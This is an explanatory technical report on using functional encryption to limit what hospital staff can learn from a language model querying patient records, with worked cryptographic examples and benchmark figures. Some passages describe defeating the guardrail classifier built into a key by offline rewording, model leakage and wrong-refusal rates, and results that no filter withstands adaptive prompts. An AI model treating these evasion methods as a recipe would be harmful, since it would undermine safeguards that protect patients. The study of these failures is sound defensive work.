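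Attribute-based schemes for ordinary policies stay secure when any number of keys are pooled, and they need only moderate computation. Unbounded collusion resistance for a function as complicated as a language model requires far heavier tools, of the kind used to build indistinguishability obfuscation. Even this protection doesn't stop key holders from combining the outputs they are allowed to see. Anyone with enough keys for weighted sums of the same vector can solve for the vector, as with the split layers, and the security definitions permit this.

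### Hidden weights and a public encryption key

Both definitions protect only x, the encrypted data. An owner whose weights are secret also needs function hiding, often called function privacy, which means that a functional key reveals nothing about its function beyond the results. With a public encryption key, this property gives very little protection because, as Boneh and colleagues observe, a key holder can always encrypt an input of their own and see what the key returns. For example, if a key hides the weights (3, 5) and returns weighted sums, its holder can encrypt (1, 0) to get 3 and (0, 1) to get 5. Recovering a row of 768 weights this way takes 768 encryptions, which a laptop could do within an hour.

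A whole language model is much harder to recover this way because it is not linear and returns only text. Still, someone with a functional key and the public encryption key can invent patients, encrypt their records and ask as many permitted questions as they like offline, without being logged or charged. An owner can cap query tokens to stop users from collecting enough answers to copy the model, but not after handing out both keys.

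The remedy is to keep the encryption key secret so that only the owner can encrypt. Function privacy then becomes a meaningful goal, but the clerk can no longer encrypt a question, and the design becomes one based on query tokens.

### The authority, and keys that never expire

Neither definition lets the attacker be the key authority, so neither limits what the authority can read. A thief who copies the master secret key can read just as much, including ciphertexts from years ago. The authority's access matters less when the hospital is the authority and encrypts its own records, since it can read them anyway. It matters a lot if several hospitals share one authority, or if patients encrypt data they don't want the hospital to see in full.

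In their 2012 survey, Boneh and colleagues describe two ways to reduce that power. In some attribute-based schemes, several independent authorities each issue keys for their own attributes, so no single authority has to vouch for everyone. In the other approach, the setting for which Sahai and Seyalioglu designed their one-key scheme, each user sets up a personal public key together with the authority. That key hides which function the user may compute, and a misbehaving authority cannot decrypt messages meant for honest users. But senders have to encrypt to a particular user's key, so a hospital could not encrypt a record today for a clerk it will hire next year.

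Registered functional encryption, which cryptographers developed in the early 2020s, removes the master secret key. Each user generates their own key pair and registers the public key and a function with a curator. The curator combines the registrations into one short public key that anyone can use to encrypt. To decrypt, users combine their own secret key with a small public helper value, which they update occasionally as others join.

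The curator holds no secrets that could be stolen, and anyone can check its calculations by repeating them. Someone must still make sure that the clerk registers for F_clerk and not for the identity function, but an auditor can see a false registration, unlike a key issued in secret. Registered schemes for arbitrary functions currently rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, while pairings are enough for narrower classes, such as weighted sums.

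None of these guarantees lets the authority revoke a key it has issued. Suppose a clerk leaves in June and keeps a copy of the key. The usual solution is to build dates into the functions, so that the June key returns ⊥ for anything encrypted in July, and not to issue the clerk a July key. Boneh and colleagues suggest something similar for travellers, who could load a phone with a key that opens only data encrypted during the trip.

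This requires a new key for every user in every period, and in a bounded scheme each of those keys counts towards q. The former clerk can also still open everything encrypted up to June. The hospital can re-encrypt the old records under a new public key and delete the old files, but it cannot delete copies outside its control.

### The mathematics underneath

A security proof for functional encryption is conditional. It shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve.

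Many efficient schemes rely on the difficulty of the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem. It is set in a group, a set whose elements can be multiplied, with a starting element g. Given gᵃ, gᵇ and a third element, the task is to tell whether the third is gᵃᵇ or random. A pairing is a map on certain elliptic-curve groups that turns gᵃ and gᵇ into an element with exponent ab in a different group. The map cannot be applied again there, so pairings suit sums of products of two encrypted numbers, but not of three or more. A large quantum computer would solve both the Diffie-Hellman problem and the problems behind pairing-based schemes. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that such machines would break elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, though the quantum computers of the time could not crack any real key.

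The main alternative is learning with errors. Someone picks secret numbers, say (2, 5), and publishes equations about them modulo 17 with small errors added. For the coefficients (3, 4), the true result is 3·2 + 4·5 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17, and the published value might be 10. Two equations would be enough to find the secret if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns, even on a quantum computer. The problem is equivalent to one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

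Real systems mostly use a structured version of LWE, called Ring-LWE or Module-LWE. The table of coefficients consists of square blocks, and one row of numbers determines each block. A 256 by 256 block therefore takes 256 numbers to store instead of 65,536. This makes the system smaller and faster, but the pattern might help an attacker.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. One contains a quantum algorithm for some structured problems. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports the assessment of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers who saw the results in advance. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows only slightly faster than a polynomial as the problem gets bigger. Experts had expected exponential growth.

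The review group found that even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, the algorithm would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards that rely on structured lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on shared keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices and that the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Christopher Peikert, a lattice specialist in the review group, also thought that unstructured designs now looked more secure, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

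This matters more for schemes that grow by enlarging their blocks, because the algorithm's advantage comes from larger blocks. ML-KEM keeps its blocks at 256 and gains security by adding more of them. Homomorphic encryption for neural networks usually enlarges the blocks instead, often to 32,768 or 65,536, so its long-term security margin has probably shrunk more than ML-KEM's. The same would be true of functional encryption or reusable garbled circuits built on such a scheme.

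Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that an attack on today's deployed systems would need resources "of astronomical proportions", and that the research does not improve any classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a stake in the question, but her account agrees with the review group's. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was more concerned and called for alternative foundations for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup" (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026). IT-Administrator also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

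In the official reaction on 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. British officials said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026). The public therefore cannot know whether pairings or Diffie-Hellman groups are affected.

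The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the advice. A hospital can follow it for its web traffic and signatures, but there is no standard to move to for functional encryption, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't do what a functional key does.

The hospital could put an ML-KEM layer around its encrypted records to protect them from anyone who steals the files. The layer would not restrict the clerk, who has to remove it to use the functional key. If the scheme underneath relies on pairings, a clerk who keeps the files could decrypt them in full once a large enough quantum computer exists. Psychiatric notes stay sensitive for as long as the patient lives, so a scheme based on unstructured learning with errors is safer for such records, though its keys and ciphertexts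 are larger.

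## Can encryption enforce a rule about what a query means?

The key for F_clerk enforces the role policy as its author wrote it, including any mistakes. To make the key, the authority first writes F_clerk as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of gates such as AND and OR that turns input bits into output bits. The security definitions require that the clerk learn nothing beyond the circuit's output, F_clerk(q, D). They are still met if that output is an answer the hospital would have refused.

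The encryption can therefore enforce a rule only as well as the hospital can write that rule as a circuit. This is easy for rules about a document's owner, department, date or label, but much harder for a rule such as "no diagnosis questions".

### Rules about labels

Suppose every document in a patient's record carries an eight-bit department code, and a clerk may read only billing documents. Checking that two codes match takes eight gates to compare the bits and seven AND gates to combine the results. That is very little computation compared with the billions of multiplications a language model does for each token it writes.

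Such a rule can also do its work before the model reads anything. Let D_clerk be the documents in D whose labels list the clerk's role. Instead of testing the question, the hospital can define

F_clerk(q, D) = M(q, D_clerk)

and let the clerk ask anything. The model never receives the psychiatrist's note, so it cannot repeat it, however the clerk words the question. This also suits the indistinguishability game better than a rule about questions does. Two versions of the record that differ only in the note have the same D_clerk, so they give the same answer to every question, and the guarantee always covers the pair.

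*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement without encryption, on an invented clinic whose staff include doctors, nurses and billing specialists. A short program between the assistant and the documents releases a document only if the requester's role is on the document's list and, for documents about a person, only if the clinic has assigned that person to the requester. The program never reads the question. Across all 2,520 pairings of 24 people with 105 documents, it released 259 and withheld 2,261, exactly as the written policy required. This perfect match is expected because the program follows the same rules as the answer key, and a circuit version would match too.

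Efficient encryption schemes with rules like these already exist for weighted sums. In *Inner-Product Functional Encryption with Fine-Grained Access Control*, Abdalla, Catalano and colleagues attach a Boolean formula over attributes to each ciphertext, and a key returns its weighted sum only if the holder's attributes satisfy the formula.

Someone still has to write the labels, and a hospital with a million old documents would like software to do it. Thornton and colleagues had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI label the clinic's documents, one of them in two settings, and ran the same gate on the results. The models picked the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Depending on the model, the gate released between 9 and 64 pairings that the policy forbade and blocked between 26 and 100 that it allowed. When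 a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed. Larger models were not reliably better, and a majority vote over the five runs barely helped.

The likely reason is that a lab report shows what it is about but not whom the clinic allows to read it. One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements about the right label, but that would not explain why a model's own answers were inconsistent. A hospital could let a model choose the category and have a person decide which roles may read each category. Thornton and colleagues suggest something similar but have not tested it.

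Encryption makes a wrong label harder to correct. The hospital can fix a label on its own server as soon as someone notices the error, but any ciphertext the billing company already holds contains the old label, and the company can keep its copy.

Labels are also coarse. An insurance claim usually lists both the procedure and the diagnosis that justifies it, so a label on the whole document lets the clerk see either both or neither.

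### Rules about meaning

To block diagnosis questions, the circuit has to detect them by meaning. No short list of conditions can do that, so the hospital would train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to give each question a score. The policy P would refuse any question that scores above a threshold, and the authority would build the classifier into the key.

Encryption enforces a classifier's wrong decisions as strictly as its right ones. Suppose a very crude classifier adds 3 points for the word "diagnosis", adds 2 for "psychiatrist", subtracts 2 for "codes", and refuses any question that scores 2 or more. "What did the psychiatrist write?" scores 2, so the clerk gets ⊥. "Why does she take lithium?" scores 0 and goes through, although lithium is mainly a treatment for bipolar disorder. "Does the insurer need her diagnosis for this claim?" scores 3, so the clerk cannot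 do an ordinary part of the job. A modern classifier would handle all three questions correctly, but it will make other mistakes.

A clerk who holds a functional key can look for those mistakes offline. If each rewording independently has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of finding one that works. A script could try that many without anyone at the hospital knowing. With query tokens, the hospital would see the attempts and could replace the classifier, but it cannot change the classifier inside a key it has already issued.

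P could check the model's answer as well as the question. That would catch a reply that names bipolar disorder. But the clerk could ask whether the reason for the prescription is on the insurer's list of chronic mental illnesses, and the answer "yes" would reveal the kind of illness without naming it.

There are also theoretical reasons not to expect a perfect filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering the answers can be infeasible too. NIST has published a proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt, and a classifier inside a key is a guardrail that cannot be changed once the key is issued.

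Hospital staff may disagree about the right decisions. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked three security experts to judge whether written evidence authorised an action in 200 cases. All three agreed on 186, and the rules in those cases were clearer than "no diagnosis questions".

### How well models apply written access rules

How useful such a key is depends on the quality of its classifier. Text-to-SQL, in which a model turns an ordinary question into a database query, is a clean test because a short program can check whether the query uses anything forbidden. Klisura and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier figure for GPT-4o-mini, added four roles to each database in Spider and BIRD, two public collections of such questions. One role can read everything, one only some tables, one all tables but only some columns, and one very little.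 A program labelled each question as permitted or forbidden for the role asking, which produced about 19,600 test queries over 153 databases from Spider and 35,800 over 80 databases from BIRD.

They compared three ways of getting a model to respect the rules:

- **One prompt.** The model receives the question, the role and the access rules, and either writes the query or refuses.
- **Writer and checker.** One model writes the query without seeing the rules, and GPT-4o-mini then checks it against them.
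- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train a small model further on Spider questions paired with the correct query or refusal.

The reported scores are precision, the share of refusals that were correct, and recall, the share of forbidden questions that the system refused. The table shows the corresponding errors for prompts without worked examples, as the share of refusals that were wrong and the share of forbidden questions that the system did not refuse.

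| System | Spider: forbidden questions answered | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden questions answered | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 29% | 9% | 24% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, writer and checker | 14% | 11% | 5% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B, one prompt | 44% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B, writer and checker | 16% | 9% | 13% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 7% | 6% | 19% | 44% |

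The checker helped a great deal, but the choice of checking model mattered. When Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, it refused 95% of the forbidden ones, but about half of its refusals were wrong. Fine-tuning gave the best results on Spider but carried over badly to BIRD, which has larger databases and longer rules. It also made the permitted answers more useful on Spider, where the fine-tuned Mistral-7B wrote a correct query 76% of the time, compared with 34% on BIRD.

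Every design had trouble with long policies. With GPT-4o-mini as both writer and checker on BIRD, precision fell from 86% for short policies (2,700 characters on average) to 53% for long ones (22,700 on average), while recall stayed at 94% or above. The paper also reports a "leakage" rate that rises to 33% on the long policies, and describes it as the share of forbidden questions that the system answered. That cannot be right if the system refused 97% of forbidden questions. The figures do fit the share of permitted questions that the system refused.

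Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then printed the forbidden query underneath. If such a model ran inside a functional key, the clerk could read the entire output, including the forbidden query.

Klisura and colleagues also gave the first role full access in every database, so their fine-tuned models could have learned to judge permission partly from the role's name. Shu and Lin (2026) found a similar shortcut in *Governed Deduction*, where they built matched pairs from the Spider half, each with the same query and rules but one permitted role and one forbidden role. In their first version the permitted role was always User_1, and a simple classifier scored 100% from the role's name alone. After they shuffled the names, their simple classifiers fell to chance (50%), while a program that applied the rules still scored 100%.

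The models in that study are now old. Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, ran a harder version of the test on newer ones. They had a language model propose realistic roles for 53 databases and kept a set of roles only if at least three of four experts approved it, which gave 21,502 combinations of question and role. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered when it should have refused, or used a column the role may not read, on 2.6% of Spider questions, 10.5% of BIRD questions and 17.8% of questions from LiveSQLBench, a collection modelled on business databases. It wrongly refused 2.0%, 0.7% and 4.5%, respectively.

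They also tried leaving the forbidden columns out of the prompt, which is close to giving the model only D_clerk. On BIRD, DeepSeek-Coder then produced the correct forbidden query 54 times per run of 1,534 questions, down from 329. But the models rarely refused. They usually built a query from the columns they could see, and GPT-5-mini's overall error rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. A clerk using a key for M(q, D_clerk) would learn less about the psychiatrist's note but might get a confident wrong answer instead.

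A good model can apply an access rule almost perfectly when both the rule and the facts are explicit. Jing and colleagues collected 1,215 test requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems for writing access rules, and labeled them with the systems' own engines. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, was right on 99.1%, with ten wrong refusals and one wrong approval, which was for a user who asked to view a folder but owned only a document inside it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model made for applying written policies, wrongly refused 174 of the 767 requests that the rules allowed, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 that they forbade.

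An ordinary program applies these rules without error, though, so the key doesn't need to contain a model. Models do much worse where no such program exists. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants 125 workplace tasks that required them to pass on the necessary facts and leave out the sensitive ones, guided only by ordinary office norms. Depending on the model, the assistant disclosed something sensitive in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. The model that disclosed sensitive facts least often also left out almost half of the necessary ones. In Thornton and colleagues' test on 214 disclosures from court cases about the HIPAA privacy rule, the most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

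The rule "no diagnosis questions" is closer to office norms than to a Cedar policy. Both database studies took their questions from existing collections, so no user reworded a question after a refusal. Error rates would probably be higher for a determined clerk who did.

### What permitted answers reveal together

Even under a perfect policy, the researcher could combine permitted answers to learn something forbidden. Suppose the researcher may ask for totals but not for anything about a single patient. The researcher asks about March and learns that the hospital admitted 41 patients, 12 of whom have a diagnosis of depression. The researcher then asks about 1 to 30 March and learns that it admitted 40, 11 of whom have the diagnosis. The one patient admitted on 31 March must therefore have depression, and the researcher may well know who she is.

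In a scheme for weighted sums, the encrypted data is a list of 41 zeros and ones. One key has the weights (1, …, 1, 1) and the other has (1, …, 1, 0). Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives (0, …, 0, 1), which picks out the last patient. The security game does not protect her, because two lists that differ only in her entry have different totals for March. A rule against counting small groups does not help, since groups of 40 and 41 would pass any reasonable minimum.

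The hospital can set a query budget, which caps the number of answers each researcher gets, if it uses query tokens or issues a separate key for each question. Two answers are enough for the subtraction, so a cap alone will not stop it. For weighted sums, the authority can also check before issuing each key whether any combination of the weights issued so far isolates one patient. The check must cover every researcher's keys, since two researchers could each ask one of the questions and combine their answers. The authority must then stay online and keep records for years, and an honest study may have to stop when its budget runs out.

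**Added noise.** The standard approach is differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that one person's data makes little difference to them. If X and X′ are two datasets that differ in one person's entry, an answering method f is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[f(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(X′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.5, no answer is more than about 1.65 times as likely with one version of her entry as with the other. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε = 2 to a count achieves this, with an average error of 2. The difference between the researcher's two totals then has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a difference of 1 quite well.

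The noise has to come from the key, because the researcher could remove noise added by software. Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis (2025), in *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, describe keys that return f(x) + ν, where the holder knows f but cannot find the noise ν. Decrypting twice gives the same noisy answer, so the researcher cannot average the noise away by repeating the decryption. The same key must not work on two datasets, or subtracting one answer from the other would cancel the noise. The 2025 scheme attaches a label, such as the name of a study, to each ciphertext and combines only ciphertexts with the same label. It takes milliseconds but computes only weighted sums. An earlier design, *Heal the Privacy* (2022), also combined functional encryption with noisy queries and supported only one kind of sum.

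Noise reduces accuracy, mostly for small groups. An average error of 2 is a sixth of the 12 cases in March, but less than 0.2% of 1,200 cases among 4,000 patients. The privacy losses also add up. Twenty answers at ε = 0.5 bring the combined ε to 10, which permits a ratio of about 22,000 and guarantees almost nothing, so the authority has to track the combined ε and stop answering when it gets too high. *Differential Privacy* (2011) points out that a query that revealed nothing would be useless. It measures the leakage about one person when an attacker already knows everybody else's values, which is nearly the researcher's position after the second total.

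None of this suits the other two roles. A physician who asks about one patient's kidney function needs the exact value, and the clerk cannot submit a claim with a noisy procedure code.

The hospital could offer the researcher a menu of fixed query templates, such as "How many patients in [age band] came back within 30 days of [condition] in [quarter]?" Checking P then only requires looking up the query in a list, so the key needs no classifier. If the age bands do not overlap and the hospital finalizes each quarter's data before anyone may query it, the researcher cannot ask for groups that differ by one patient. If the menu included both "over 65" and "over 66", the researcher could subtract one count from the other to get the count for patients aged exactly 66. If the dataset grew daily, subtracting yesterday's total from today's would give the count for patients added today.

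The drawback is that researchers must apply for each new kind of question and wait. They also have little reason left to use a language model, since an ordinary database query can fill in a template.

### After the answer arrives

Functional encryption controls which answers a user can compute, but not what the user does with them. A physician who may read the psychiatrist's note can repeat it to the clerk or paste it into a public chatbot without violating any of the security definitions. Totals with differentially private noise are a partial exception, because further processing cannot weaken their privacy guarantee, but the physician receives exact answers. The hospital has to deter such disclosure through professional duties, the threat of dismissal and the law.

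## Which parts of a language model can the efficient schemes compute, and at what cost?

Only inner-product and quadratic functional encryption schemes run at a reasonable speed, and neither can compute softmax or the other non-linear steps of a transformer. A key from one of these schemes therefore lets its holder compute one step of the model and see the result unencrypted.

### Weighted sums from a Diffie-Hellman group

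*Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* (Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues, 2015) gives the simplest scheme for weighted sums, or inner products. In one of its examples, a teacher's key holds the weights 60%, 30% and 10%, and turns a student's encrypted marks into a course grade without revealing the marks.

The master secret is a list s with one number for each position in the data. The scheme works in a group with a starting element g. The example in the table uses g = 2 modulo 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents are taken modulo 11.

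| Step | In general | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Pick secret numbers sᵢ and publish hᵢ = g^sᵢ | s = (3, 5), so h = (8, 9) |
| Encrypt x | Pick a random r and output g^r and, for each i, hᵢ^r · g^xᵢ | x = (2, 1) and r = 4 give 16, then 8 and 12 |
| Make a key for weights y | Output s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … | y = (1, 3) gives 3 + 15 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11 |
| Decrypt | Raise each entry to the power yᵢ, multiply, divide by (g^r)^key, and find the exponent of g | 8 · 12³ / 16⁷ = 9 = 2⁵, so the answer is 5 |

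The answer is correct, since 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. Each entry of the ciphertext is g^xᵢ multiplied by a mask, hᵢ^r. The key holder raises each entry to the power yᵢ and multiplies the results, which combines the masks into one. The holder can compute this combined mask from g^r and the key, then divide it out. The key contains only the total 3·1 + 5·3, so it doesn't help the holder remove the mask from a single entry.

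Decryption yields g⁵, and the holder must then recover the 5. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for large exponents in a secure group, so the scheme works only when the result is small enough to find by search. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the owner rounds those numbers and the model's weights to 8-bit integers. Every weighted sum then lies between about −67 million and 67 million. With a stored table of a million powers of g, the search takes at most about 130 steps.

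Raising the ciphertext entries to the powers given by the weights takes most of the computation. A program can finish one weighted sum in about 4,600 group multiplications by first multiplying together the entries that share a weight. A matrix with 4,096 rows therefore needs about 19 million group multiplications per token. At a microsecond each, these would take one processor core about 19 seconds, compared with milliseconds for the same product without encryption.

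Anyone can also change a ciphertext without reading it. Multiplying the entry 8 in the example by g gives 16, which changes the hidden x from (2, 1) to (3, 1), and the key for (1, 3) then returns 6. A tampered patient record would decrypt without warning. *Chosen-Ciphertext Security for Inner Product FE* (Nguyen, 2025) gives the first general constructions for several encryptors that stay secure even if the attacker can get altered ciphertexts decrypted.

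The 2015 security proof covers only attackers who choose their two test messages before they see the public key. Shweta Agrawal, Benoît Libert and Damien Stehlé removed this restriction in 2016, according to *Practical Fully Secure Unrestricted Inner Product Functional Encryption modulo p*. Their Diffie-Hellman version adds only one group element to the ciphertext.

### The lattice version

Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé also built a version from learning with errors. Trivedi describes its four algorithms. The example below uses them with the same x and y, modulo q = 1,000.

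1. **Setup.** The authority picks a random table A and a secret table Z of small integers, and publishes A and U = ZA. Let A be the column (123, 456), and let the rows of Z be (1, −1) and (0, 1). Then U is (667, 456).
2. **Encrypt.** The sender picks a random s and small errors e₀ and e₁, and scales x up by 100. The ciphertext has two parts, c₀ = As + e₀ and c₁ = Us + e₁ + 100x. With s = 7, e₀ = (1, −1) and e₁ = (0, 1), these are (862, 191) and (869, 293).
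3. **Make a key.** The key for y = (1, 3) is the same weighted sum of the rows of Z, which is 1·(1, −1) + 3·(0, 1) = (1, 2).
4. **Decrypt.** The holder computes 1·869 + 3·293 = 748 and 1·862 + 2·191 = 244, both modulo 1,000, and subtracts to get 504. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 5.

The extra 4 is the remaining error, which must stay well below half the scaling factor. The entries of Z must therefore be small, and q must be large compared with the biggest possible answer. Decryption takes only ordinary multiplications and additions, with no search for an exponent. But the key is a long vector, while the Diffie-Hellman scheme's key is a single number.

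### Adding a role check

Anyone who holds a key for y can use it on every ciphertext made with the same public key. Abdalla and colleagues showed in 2020 that roles cannot be enforced simply by wrapping the inner-product ciphertext in attribute-based encryption, so that only permitted roles can open the outer layer. If a record's policy admits physicians but not researchers, a physician can remove the outer layer and pass the inner ciphertext to a researcher, whose key then returns a weighted sum that neither was allowed to have.

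The construction ties the attributes and the weights together in a single key, so there is no layer to remove. It also limits the damage from issuing many keys. Only keys whose attributes satisfy a record's policy reveal anything about that record, so a hundred keys for billing data reveal nothing about the psychiatric notes.

The version that accepts Boolean formulas uses pairings. The lattice version can check only that the identity in the key equals the identity in the ciphertext, because the proof technique fails when several attributes satisfy the same policy. A hospital that wants protection against quantum computers would therefore encrypt a separate copy for each role.

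*SACfe* (Dowerah, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) hides the attributes and the weights as well as the data. Its role check is itself an inner product, which must equal zero. If a document from department 2 carries the vector (1, 2) and the clerk's key carries (2, −1), the result is 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0 and the key works. A document from department 3 carries (1, 3), which gives −1. Decryption adds a random multiple of this result to the answer, so a nonzero result scrambles the answer. The two halves of a key also contain random numbers that add up to zero only within that key, which stops users from combining the role check from one key with the weights from another.

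Other schemes let several organisations encrypt separately. Nguyen points out that these organisations cannot encrypt each result under its own ordinary key, because none of them alone knows the result. In Agrawal, Tomida and Yadav (2023), *Attribute-Based Multi-Input FE (and more) for Attribute-Weighted Sums*, each record has a public part and a private part. A key applies a function to the public parts and uses the results as weights in a sum of the private parts. To count readmissions among patients over 65, the ages could be public and the readmissions private. Three patients aged 70, 50 and 80 with readmission values 1, 1 and 0 give 1·1 + 0·1 + 1·0 = 1. A patient could also restrict the use of their data to studies run by certain specialists.

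The function of the public part, which everyone can see, can be fairly complicated, but the private part enters only through a weighted sum. The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses the test messages in advance. *Multi-Client Functional Encryption with Public Inputs and Strong Security* (Nguyen, Phan and Pointcheval, 2024) removes that assumption for plain weighted sums under role policies. These schemes work well for the researcher's counts and averages, but not for the clerk and the physician, who need text.

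### What fits in a transformer layer

| Step in the layer | Arithmetic | Efficient scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Making Q, K and V, and the other multiplications by weight matrices | Weighted sums with fixed weights | Inner-product |
| The attention scores QKᵀ | Products of two encrypted numbers | Quadratic |
| Softmax, layer normalisation, ReLU and similar functions | Exponentials, divisions, roots, comparisons | None |
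| Mixing the values by their attention shares | Weighted sums whose weights depend on the data | None without exposing the shares |

For the steps in the first row, the owner issues one key per row of the weight matrix, and the holder decrypts the output one number at a time.

An attention score is the inner product of one token's query and another token's key. For tokens with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, it equals hᵢᵀMhⱼ, where the fixed matrix M comes from the model's weights. This score is quadratic in the encrypted hidden states. Inner-product decryption keys return only weighted sums of encrypted numbers, so no set of these keys can return the score and nothing else. Someone with decryption keys for every entry of the query matrix Q and the key matrix K could compute the scores in the clear, but would then see both matrices.

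Softmax and the other non-linear steps need unencrypted inputs, so the machines in the split-layer design decrypt at every layer. The alternatives are to run these steps inside trusted hardware, use fully homomorphic encryption for them, or replace them with polynomials that an encryption scheme can handle.

### Products of two encrypted numbers

Quadratic functional encryption returns sums such as 4x₁² + 3x₁x₂ for coefficients fixed in the key. An inner-product scheme could do this too, but the sender would have to multiply every pair of numbers first and encrypt the products, and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 8.4 million distinct products. A quadratic scheme encrypts only the numbers and lets the key holder form the products.

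Pairings make this possible because they multiply two hidden exponents. To see the idea, suppose the encrypted numbers are 2 and 3, and the ciphertext hides them with the masks 5 and 1, as 7 and 4. The holder uses a pairing to obtain 7·4 = 28, which is 6 plus a correction of 22:

(2 + 5)(3 + 1) = 2·3 + 2·1 + 5·3 + 5·1

The correction is a weighted sum of the encrypted numbers and the masks, so an inner-product key can supply it. The computation takes place in the exponents, and the holder sees only the 6 at the end, after a search like the one in the simpler scheme. Abdalla and colleagues noted in 2020 that inner-product schemes are used in this way to build quadratic ones, and at that time they knew of only two families of public-key schemes for quadratic functions. Lattice versions exist, but Trivedi considers them substantially less efficient than the inner-product scheme.

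Applying a quadratic scheme to attention would be slow. For a patient record of 1,000 tokens, an attention head scores each token against itself and every earlier token, which gives about 500,000 scores. If the head's queries have 128 entries, each score needs at least 128 pairings. At half a millisecond per pairing, one head would take about nine hours on one core, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would take about a year. Splitting the work across more cores would reduce the time, but the key holder would still receive all the scores in the clear.

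Stacking layers is harder. A network that squares its weighted sums is quadratic after one layer, as in (x₁ + 3x₂)² = x₁² + 6x₁x₂ + 9x₂². The second layer would involve products of four encrypted numbers, and the twelfth would involve products of 4,096. A quadratic key can therefore handle only one such layer before someone has to decrypt.

### How enough keys reveal everything

Suppose someone with the key for y = (1, 3) also gets a key for (1, 1). In the Diffie-Hellman example, that second key is 3 + 5 = 8, and decryption gives 8 · 12 / 16⁸ = 8 = 2³, so the second weighted sum is 3. The holder now has two equations:

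x₁ + 3x₂ = 5
x₁ + x₂ = 3

Subtracting them gives 2x₂ = 2, so x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 2, which is the entire encrypted vector.

The same method recovers the master secret from the keys. They satisfy s₁ + 3s₂ = 7 and s₁ + s₂ = 8 modulo 11, so s = (3, 5). The holder can now make a key for any weights and decrypt anything encrypted under this public key. In the 2015 scheme, then, an owner who issues as many independent keys as the vector has entries reveals the master secret.

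For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, solving the equations takes about 70 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do within about a minute. After that, recovering each further hidden state takes no more work than one matrix multiplication. Abdalla and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a stronger scheme would not help, because the permitted answers are enough to work out the input.

Roles that pool their keys are more likely to recover the hidden state. If three roles each hold keys for 1,500 different rows, any two together have 3,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns, but all three have 4,500, which is usually enough to solve for the hidden state. The owner has several partial remedies.

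**Fewer keys.** Withholding the keys for some rows, as in the split-layer design, hides less than it seems to, because the entries of the hidden state are usually small integers. For example, someone with only the key for (1, 3) learns that x₁ + 3x₂ = 5. If neither number is negative, x must be (2, 1) or (5, 0). A full-size hidden state of 4,096 8-bit entries contains at most 32,768 bits of information, and each weighted sum reveals up to 27 bits. In principle, not many more than 1,200 rows could determine the hidden state, although finding it from so few would be much harder than solving linear equations.

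**Noise.** If noise makes the keys return 6 and 2 instead of 5 and 3, the same equations give (0, 2) instead of (2, 1). The key itself has to add the noise, as with the researcher's totals, or the holder can remove it. Noise also makes the model less accurate, and Trivedi notes that nobody has worked out how the errors would build up over the layers of a transformer.

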